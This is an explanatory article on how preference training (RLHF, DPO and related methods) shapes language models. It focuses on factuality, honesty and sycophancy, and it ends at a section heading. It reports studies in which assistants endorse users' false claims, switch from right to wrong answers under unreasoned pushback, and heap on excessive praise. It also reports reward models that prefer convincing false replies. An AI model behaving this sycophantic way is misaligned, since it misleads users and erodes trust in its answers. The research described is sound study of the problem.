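# Preference optimisation and its effect on factuality and agreement in language models

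## Preference training and the behaviours it affects

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them in stages. In one of the later stages, called preference optimisation, the model is trained on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. This training shapes much of what users notice in a chatbot, including its tone, the length of its answers and how it responds when a user gets a fact wrong. It can also make the answers more or less accurate, even if whoever made the judgements didn't check any facts.

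### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing time. The developer has the model predict each next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model to make the right token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, work on the base model took about 47 days and all later training took about nine.

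A pretrained model has learned many facts, but it has also learned to continue text as its sources would, including their mistakes. If enough web pages call Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a reasonable prediction in some contexts, even though the capital is Canberra. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert that misconception half the time.

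Supervised fine-tuning narrows the model's behaviour. People, or other models, write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. The number of examples varies widely. Meta stopped at 27,540 for the chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023), while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model had about 2.2 million, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). After this stage, the model answers questions that it might previously only have continued. But it is still imitating the examples, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective rewards the model for making the written words probable, without treating an invented fact as a worse departure from them than a harmless choice of synonym.

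In the preference step, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The chosen and rejected answers form a preference pair. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user, another model or a fact-checking program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on human preferences to score answers. The developer then trains the language model (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it was before the preference step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods aim to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

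Recent pipelines often add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the reward by checking an answer against a known solution or a test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two open pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, that both use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then this stage. The developers of Mellum 2 used verifiable rewards in place of RLHF. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every prompt in their training set, so they did not need a reward model, whose noise might obscure the training signal.

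A general chatbot can hardly rely only on rewards that a program can check, because many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have no answer that a program can verify. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early instruction-following models, while classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company weighs together for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them.

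### Why developers turned to comparisons

People can often tell which of two things is better even if they couldn't make either one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it. They also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than numerical scores.

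*Llama 2* observes that a model that imitates written answers can do no better than the best of its writers, while an annotator can still choose sensibly between two answers that are better than any they could write. The paper likens this to people who aren't artists but can still appreciate and criticise art. It also reports that when 180 handwritten answers were compared with samples from the fine-tuned model, the samples were often about as good, which suggested moving annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

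The technique started in video games and simulated robotics. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips one to two seconds long, and used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times larger. Length accounted for about five points of the gain. Ouyang and colleagues then applied RLHF to instructions of every kind to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in a training set of 33,000; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labellers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, a model over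 a hundred times its size. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which replaced the reward model and the reinforcement learning with one much simpler training objective.

However, good outputs are easier to recognise in some domains than in others. A judge can see whether a clip shows a backflip, but a judge who doesn't know whether Canberra is the capital of Australia must either look it up or go by how the answer sounds. Careful annotators also disagree. Those who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Labels also reflect the priorities the judges worked under. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

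### Truthful, honest, calibrated

Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney." A good answer corrects this to Canberra and perhaps adds that Sydney is the largest city. The table gives four poorer answers, each beside the same model's answer to the neutral question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Answer to the user | Answer to the neutral question | Truthful? | Honest? | Fault |
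|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's Sydney." | Sydney | No | Yes | Ignorance |
| "Yes, it's Sydney." | Canberra | No | No | Sycophantic agreement |
| "It's Canberra, without any doubt." | Canberra, but the model is often wrong when it sounds this sure | Yes | Yes, as to the city | Overconfidence |
| "I can't say which city it is." | Canberra | Yes | No lie, but it withholds the answer | Needless abstention |

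The first two answers have the same wording, and only the neutral question distinguishes them. Truthfulness means asserting nothing false, while honesty means saying what the model's internal state represents as true, whether or not it is. The ignorant model is therefore honest but not truthful, because it sincerely states something false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, judging truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the world and honesty by comparing them with its beliefs.

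Researchers disagree about whether to measure honesty or truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues settled for truthfulness because they had no way to infer what their model believed. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard, partly because a system under pressure both to be honest and to state a falsehood could do both by coming to believe the falsehood. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that most tests of truthfulness measure how much a model knows. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to lie, and compare that with what it states under pressure. By this definition, saying that a model "knows" Australia's capital means only that it reliably answers "Canberra" to neutral questions.

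Across 27 models, none later than early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models also differed in how their developers fine-tuned them, so the negative correlation doesn't establish that scale makes models lie. Still, the results make it hard to treat a high score for knowledge as a measure of honesty.

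Factuality is the share of checkable claims in an answer that reliable sources support. A longer reply to the same user might make five claims: that Canberra is the capital, that Parliament sits there, that the city got its name in 1913, that Sydney is in New South Wales, and that Canberra is the country's largest city. Four of the five are right, so the reply's factuality is 80 per cent, but as a whole it fails the test of truthfulness. Deleting the last claim would raise factuality to 100 per cent, as would deleting every claim except the first.

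Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a model is right, so it cannot be judged from a single reply. A model that expresses certainty on a hundred questions and gets sixty right is badly overconfident, even though its answer about Canberra was correct. Evans and colleagues would allow a standard to reject some claims that are more likely true than false if their wording suggests far more confidence than is justified.

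Abstention, or declining to answer, is compatible with truthfulness. A system that never asserts anything would be useless, but Evans and colleagues concede that it would be perfectly truthful and honest. Ren and colleagues record evasive replies separately and don't count them as lies. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. Abstaining would have been the best option for the ignorant model in the first row. In the last row, it would deprive the user of an answer the model could have given, and the reply "I don't know" would also be a false statement about what the model knows.

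### Agreement, praise and politeness

Sycophantic agreement takes two forms. A model may endorse a user's false claim, as with Sydney. Or it may answer "Canberra", meet the reply "That's wrong", and switch to Sydney although the user has given no reason. Blank and colleagues test for the switch with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answers correctly at first, each followed by objections of varying force. (A user who offers evidence is another matter, and a change of answer may then be right.)

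Studies of the first form differ in how they treat a model's ignorance. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which excludes the first row of the table. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set aside errors on prompts where the user takes no position, but count any endorsement of a false position. Their formula therefore counts "Yes, it's Sydney" even when the model doesn't know the correct answer. Rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable, and a model that knows little may look more sycophantic under the second.

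Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. If the user had written "Canberra", the correct answer would have been yes. Training that discouraged all agreement would therefore reduce false agreement but increase false disagreement. There is some evidence that a remedy can be more selective. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared a model's average internal activity on examples with and without each behaviour, then added or subtracted the difference while the model was running. Adding the difference for sycophantic agreement raised the rate of false agreement and left correct agreement almost unchanged. In the model they studied most closely, the two kinds of agreement looked nearly identical in the early layers of the network and clearly distinct by the middle ones. The questions were mostly simple arithmetic and one-line facts, though the pattern also held in other model families and in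 less scripted conversations.

Praise is another separate behaviour. "What a sharp observation! The capital is Canberra, though" flatters the user while correcting the mistake, and Vennemeyer and colleagues could increase praise with little effect on either kind of agreement. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most of the excessive praise overrated the quality of users' contributions, which a model can do without changing its position on anything. Ordinary politeness doesn't make an answer less accurate. A reply that calls Sydney a common guess before naming Canberra is tactful and correct, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns against confusing politeness with sycophancy or combining every kind of agreement into one score. Some writers use "sycophancy" broadly. OpenAI, for instance, applied it to a version of ChatGPT that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. Of these behaviours,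 only false agreement makes an answer untrue by definition.

Suppose a judge compares two replies to the Sydney user, one a warm confirmation and the other a correction. The resulting label records which reply the judge preferred, but not why, or whether the judge checked the facts. Training on such labels can still accompany real gains. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3, although part of the improvement may come from the written demonstrations also used in training. It remains an open question when training on preferences makes a model's answers truer.

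## How comparisons between answers change a model

To train a model on preference labels, the developer first has to turn them into a number that training can raise or lower. RLHF and DPO do this differently, but both rely on the same assumption about how judges choose.

### From labels to rewards

The assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

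P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

To build a reward model, the developer usually takes a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replaces its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

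loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. If seven in ten judges prefer "It's Canberra" to "Yes, it's Sydney", the best fit gives the Canberra answer a reward 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. The model would fit just as well with the Sydney answer 0.85 higher if seven in ten judges preferred that one.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy trained on them. Only the differences between these rewards matter, so a reward score has no zero point that could stand for "true" or "acceptable". The preference model also assumes that all judges share a single scale of quality. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is unreasonable when the data combine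 many raters, though they adopt the assumption for most of their analysis. If half the judges want brevity and half want detail, the fitted rewards for brief and detailed answers are equal and don't show that the judges disagree.

### Training against the reward

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. One can estimate it for a prompt by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely writes. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty on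 this divergence. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

If training could set the probability of each answer freely, the best policy would have an exact formula:

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β makes the same difference in reward change the probabilities more. Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time and "Sydney" 40 per cent, and the reward for "Canberra" is higher by 0.2. With β = 1, the odds in favour of "Canberra" are multiplied by exp(0.2), or 1.22, and its share rises to 65 per cent. With β = 0.1, they are multiplied by exp(2), or 7.4, and its share rises to 92 per cent.

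Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real model, so developers approximate the best policy by trial and error. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Another network estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if the result beats the estimate and less likely if it falls short. It also limits the size of each change, which allows several updates on the same batch of answers. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't use the extra network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *Language Models that Think,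 Chat Better* (2025) describes both algorithms with a reward that can come from a reward model or an automatic check.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this, too, amounts to an exact reweighting of the model's answers. With N = 16, an answer that scores better than 90 per cent of what the model writes becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while an answer with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The drawback is that the model must write N answers to every query. In one dialogue test by Rafailov and colleagues, the gains levelled off at around 128 answers per query.

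Best-of-N also shows how much depends on the reward model. Suppose a model gets a question right in 30 per cent of its samples. If the reward model always scores right answers above wrong ones, the top-scoring of eight samples is right 94 per cent of the time. If it always scores wrong answers higher, the top-scoring sample is right about once in 15,000 attempts.

### DPO and a worked pair

DPO comes from reading the formula for the best policy backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

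r(y) = β × ln(policy(y)/reference(y)) + β × ln Z

Any policy therefore implies a reward. An answer has a high implied reward if the policy makes it much more likely than the reference model did. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Writing "log-ratio" for ln(policy(y)/reference(y)), the reward-model loss becomes

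loss = −ln σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

This loss is easy to compute because it depends only on the probabilities that two models assign to two existing texts, so the developer doesn't need to sample any text during training.

The table shows one pair with β = 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are initially zero and the loss is ln 2.

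| | Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | β × difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +1 | −3 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Both fall | −1 | −5 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

In the middle row, the chosen answer has become 2.7 times as likely as it was and the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely, as most people would expect from preference training. In the bottom row, the chosen answer has dropped to 37 per cent of its original probability, but the loss is the same because the rejected answer has dropped even further.

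Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, weighted by how badly the policy ranks the pair. The weight is proportional to 0.5 at the start and to 0.40 in both later rows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

When the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. If the chosen answer began at 20 per cent and the rejected one at 10, the changes in the bottom row would reduce their combined probability from 30 per cent to about 7. The other answers do not appear in the loss, so nothing in it determines which of them gain.

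### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement, and it is common. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, through 1,000 passes over 100 pairs. From the first pass to the last, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308 and that of the rejected answers from −259 to −437. Developers normally use far fewer passes, but Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter model after five or six, with falls of 11.9 for chosen answers and 26.4 for rejected ones. *ACPO* (2026) reports it in models that handle images as well as text.

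DPO can make a preferred answer less likely, and the harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. If "The capital is Canberra" loses probability to "Canberra is the capital", users are no worse off. Razin and colleagues call such shifts benign, and call shifts towards much worse answers "catastrophic". They produced both kinds in a simple experiment in which a model answered with one token to show whether it agreed with a statement. They then trained the model with DPO on a single pair of answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens with notable gains were variants such as lower-case "yes".

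Their explanation is geometrical. A language model represents each token as a direction in a space of many dimensions. A DPO step that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the direction for "No" minus the direction for "Never". The subtraction removes what the two words share, including the negation, and the remainder may point towards tokens that are unrelated to "No" or opposite to it.

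Razin and colleagues found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. They had two chat models each write pairs of answers to unsafe requests, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals. Although the training was meant only to teach refusal, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals increased when the models were trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose answers were least alike, by a measure based on the model's internal states. A dataset full of pairs in which both answers name Canberra as Australia's capital, one a little more warmly, might make "Sydney" more likely in the same way, though this extrapolates from refusals to facts.

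The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement in these experiments, so similar wording is not the problem in itself. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, train on pairs of summaries that differ by only a few words, so that the factual difference stands out. They conclude that such pairs improve factual consistency more than dissimilar ones do, provided the labels are accurate enough.

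Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the fall to the KL penalty. In RLHF the penalty covers every possible answer. They prove that the DPO loss corresponds equally well to a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best policy for that problem cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 1/e of its original value (the 37 per cent in the bottom row of the table). Their loss avoids this result in theory and performed about as well as DPO in their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model.

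Experiments do not support the claim that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely, a conclusion reached in work reviewed by *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). Chosen answers became more likely when Razin and colleagues trained on sufficiently dissimilar pairs. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push against rejected answers that were already very improbable, the log-probability of chosen answers rose by about 1.2, whereas standard DPO had lowered it by 11.9. Another remedy is to add an ordinary supervised term, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that, with such a term, the implied reward of chosen answers stayed within 0.1 of zero while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2.

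It is less clear that these repairs give users better answers. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO, including some designed to protect the chosen answer, on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. The test was strict, with five runs per version and a correction for the number of comparisons, and the best version missed the threshold despite scoring four points higher. The result therefore doesn't show that the versions are equivalent, but it does suggest that protecting the chosen answer's probability need not improve accuracy much. Razin and colleagues themselves think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, because DPO has worked well there.

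### Other judges and checkable answers

None of these formulas depends on who supplied the label. Human annotation is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a system that carries out research tasks, a language model scored several attempts at each task for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. The developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, giving four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. For the Olmo 3 model that Blank and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs. Another 125,000 were labelled without a judge, always choosing the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model over one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers.

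AI judges do not always prefer the same answers as people. When Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of summaries with people's, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (67 to 70 per cent against 65 in one comparison). With a simple prompt, though, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, saw a similar bias in a reward model, and their policy's answers grew longer during training. Requiring judges to agree can reduce the influence of any single flawed judge. Ye and colleagues score each pair of summaries with two automatic measures of factuality and keep the pair only if both rate the same summary higher.

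Verifiable rewards do not depend on a judge's opinion. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, a program extracts the final answer, treats equivalent forms such as 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Because the program compares only final answers, the team removed multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without useful reasoning, and proofs, which are hard to verify by matching answers. According to Shapira and colleagues, a verifiable reward favours wrong answers only when the check is badly specified, but a reward model may favour them because it accurately reflects what the judges liked.

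The source of the preference labels can be chosen separately from the algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same form of DPO on labels from two sources, a reward model and checked answers. When the reward model ranked answers to everyday ChatGPT requests, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness judged by another model, rose from 32 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 47 to 35 per cent. Training on mathematics with checked answers raised accuracy to 59 per cent but the win rate only to 36. A mixture of the two reached 57 per cent accuracy and a 66 per cent win rate. The prompts differed as well as the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

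Truth affects preference training only through the labels or through a reward built to track it. The formulas treat careless and careful labels the same way. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the labels in human preference datasets often fail to reflect factual errors, even when the instructions told annotators to consider them. In the earlier example, a reward difference of 0.2 in favour of "Canberra" raised its share from 60 to 92 per cent at β = 0.1. The same difference in favour of "Sydney" would raise that answer's share from 40 to 83 per cent. An average difference of this kind on prompts where the user is wrong is a reward tilt, and it can increase sycophancy in an otherwise ordinary training run.

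### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

Standard DPO trains on a dataset prepared in advance, whereas PPO and GRPO train on answers the policy has just written. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found DPO slightly ahead, with its summaries beating human-written ones 61 per cent of the time against 57 for PPO. In most later comparisons, training on fresh answers has worked better.

Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the data's age by varying how often the model wrote new answers during DPO. In the offline setting, it wrote all its answers before training began. In the online setting, it wrote new ones at every update, and in an intermediate setting, it did so every ten updates.

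| Training | Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, new samples every ten updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Standard DPO was limited mainly by stale data in this experiment. With fresh samples, it did about as well as GRPO. The chosen answers also kept most of their probability in the mathematics runs, and adding a supervised term to protect them did not help. Razin and colleagues also used the model's own answers in their refusal experiment, sampled once before training, yet displacement was severe. So it may matter as much that the mathematics pairs always set a right answer against a wrong one.

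When Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, online DPO, which trains on fresh samples from the policy ranked by a reward model, outperformed offline DPO with the same human data, starting point and loss. This is surprising because the reward model learned from the original pairs, so the fresh samples add no information about what people prefer. The team also prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model and policy that can represent the same things. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier.

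They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn more from a given set of comparisons than a policy can learn directly, and reinforcement learning passes that benefit on to the policy. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They describe this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which seems fair.

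Another explanation is coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible answers the dataset includes. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only with the broadest kind of coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) presents a theory that a policy trained on its own samples improves its coverage each round, if the rounds are large enough. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, because the gap remained when they used the same penalty for straying in both versions.

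The advantage over DPO also varies with the task. Li found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an online method scored 58 per cent on school mathematics similar to the training problems, against 49 per cent with DPO. On harder competition problems, the scores for five methods, including these two, were within 0.54 points of one another.

### Reweighting the answers a model can already give

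In the formula for the best policy, each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice even a very rare answer can become more common if its factor is large enough. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million attempts, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer, it would remain very rare at β = 1. At β = 0.1, its probability would grow by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 2 per cent. Preference training can thus lead a model to give answers that users would otherwise almost never have seen.

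Training on a model's own samples can reinforce a correct answer only once the model has produced one. When every sampled solution to a mathematics problem was wrong, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the problem for that step because they had no correct answer to pair with an incorrect one. GRPO also provides no learning signal from such a group, since every answer's score equals the group average. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) accordingly describes online preference optimisation as reshaping a model's behaviour more than broadly extending it.

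A model that almost never answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital is unlikely to learn the fact from comparisons between its own replies. A fixed dataset can include answers the model would rarely produce, because the chosen answers can come from a person or a better-informed model, but the loss still doesn't guarantee that those answers become more likely.

The formula is also an idealisation because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one kind of request changes the answers to others, and the people who chose the labels may not have considered those other requests. In the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, the model trained on everyday requests got more of the mathematics problems in the test set wrong, although nobody had labelled a wrong answer to those problems as the better one.

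## How a small bias towards agreement grows in training

Researchers knew for some years that language models agree too readily with their users before they had a mathematical account of how preference training could cause this. The early studies differed on how much of the behaviour came from that training and never fully resolved the question.

### Early evidence on model size and RLHF

For one group of tests in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research after an introduction in which the user revealed a view. The questions had no correct answer, so the researchers counted how often the model picked the option that this user would pick. According to a summary by Wei, Huang and colleagues in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language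 models* (2023), larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, matched the user more often, and RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

Perez and colleagues report similar sycophancy in models after various amounts of reinforcement learning, including none, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post by nostalgebraist. RLHF was therefore not the main source of the behaviour in their tests. They suggest that pretrained models learned it from online discussions between people with similar views.

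Nostalgebraist found it odd that a model with no training as an assistant would agree so strongly, and ran one of the tests on OpenAI's models. Two pretrained models agreed with the user about 54 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, and larger pretrained models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. One of the original authors suggested that the two teams had computed different statistics, and another reader noticed a difference in the prompt. Nostalgebraist tried both changes and got much the same results, so the difference between the two companies' pretrained models remained unexplained.

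Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Google's PaLM models. Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8 per cent, and increasing it to 540 billion raised agreement by another 10 per cent. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs, raised it by 26 per cent in the smallest model. The team suspects that the models did not learn from the tuning data to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions.

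They also tested sycophantic agreement in the strict sense, using 2,500 false sums. In one prompt, a user who claims to be a professor of mathematics agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, every instruction-tuned model except the smallest rejected nearly all the sums. When the user endorsed the sums, all the models tended to switch to agreeing.

### What judges and reward models preferred

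In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in ordinary chatbot use rather than with opinion surveys. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants changed their answers between 32 per cent (GPT-4) and 86 per cent (Claude 1.3) of the time. They switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. These models are now several generations old, but the study remains important because it also examined the preference data.

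The team took 15,000 preference pairs from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 qualities, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression predicted the human choice from these comparisons. It was right on 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

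Between two otherwise equal answers, a single quality changed the chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential qualities, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Judges also favoured truthful answers. When a user is wrong, an answer usually can't be truthful and also agree with them, so the regression doesn't establish whether judges would then prefer truthfulness or agreement.

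A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 replies endorsing each one and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. They then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare this reply with a correction. It rated the false reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure alone is little evidence of how the reward model treats truth, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, only statements such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually rated it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

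Five crowd workers compared each false reply with the fuller correction, without being able to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers expected them to be more reliable than the user would have been, because they were judging someone else's belief.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat users' mistakes about authorship, and made its feedback on users' texts depend more on whether the users liked them. In a separate 52-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning also made the model more likely to adopt users' answers. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues conclude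 that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too. They add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but sycophancy remained after training with this one.

One experiment helps show how much the reward model contributes to sycophancy. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. The selected reply endorsed the misconception in about 75 per cent of cases. A perfect selector would have returned a false reply in only about 25 per cent. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a false reply even though a truthful one was available.

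### The condition for agreement to grow

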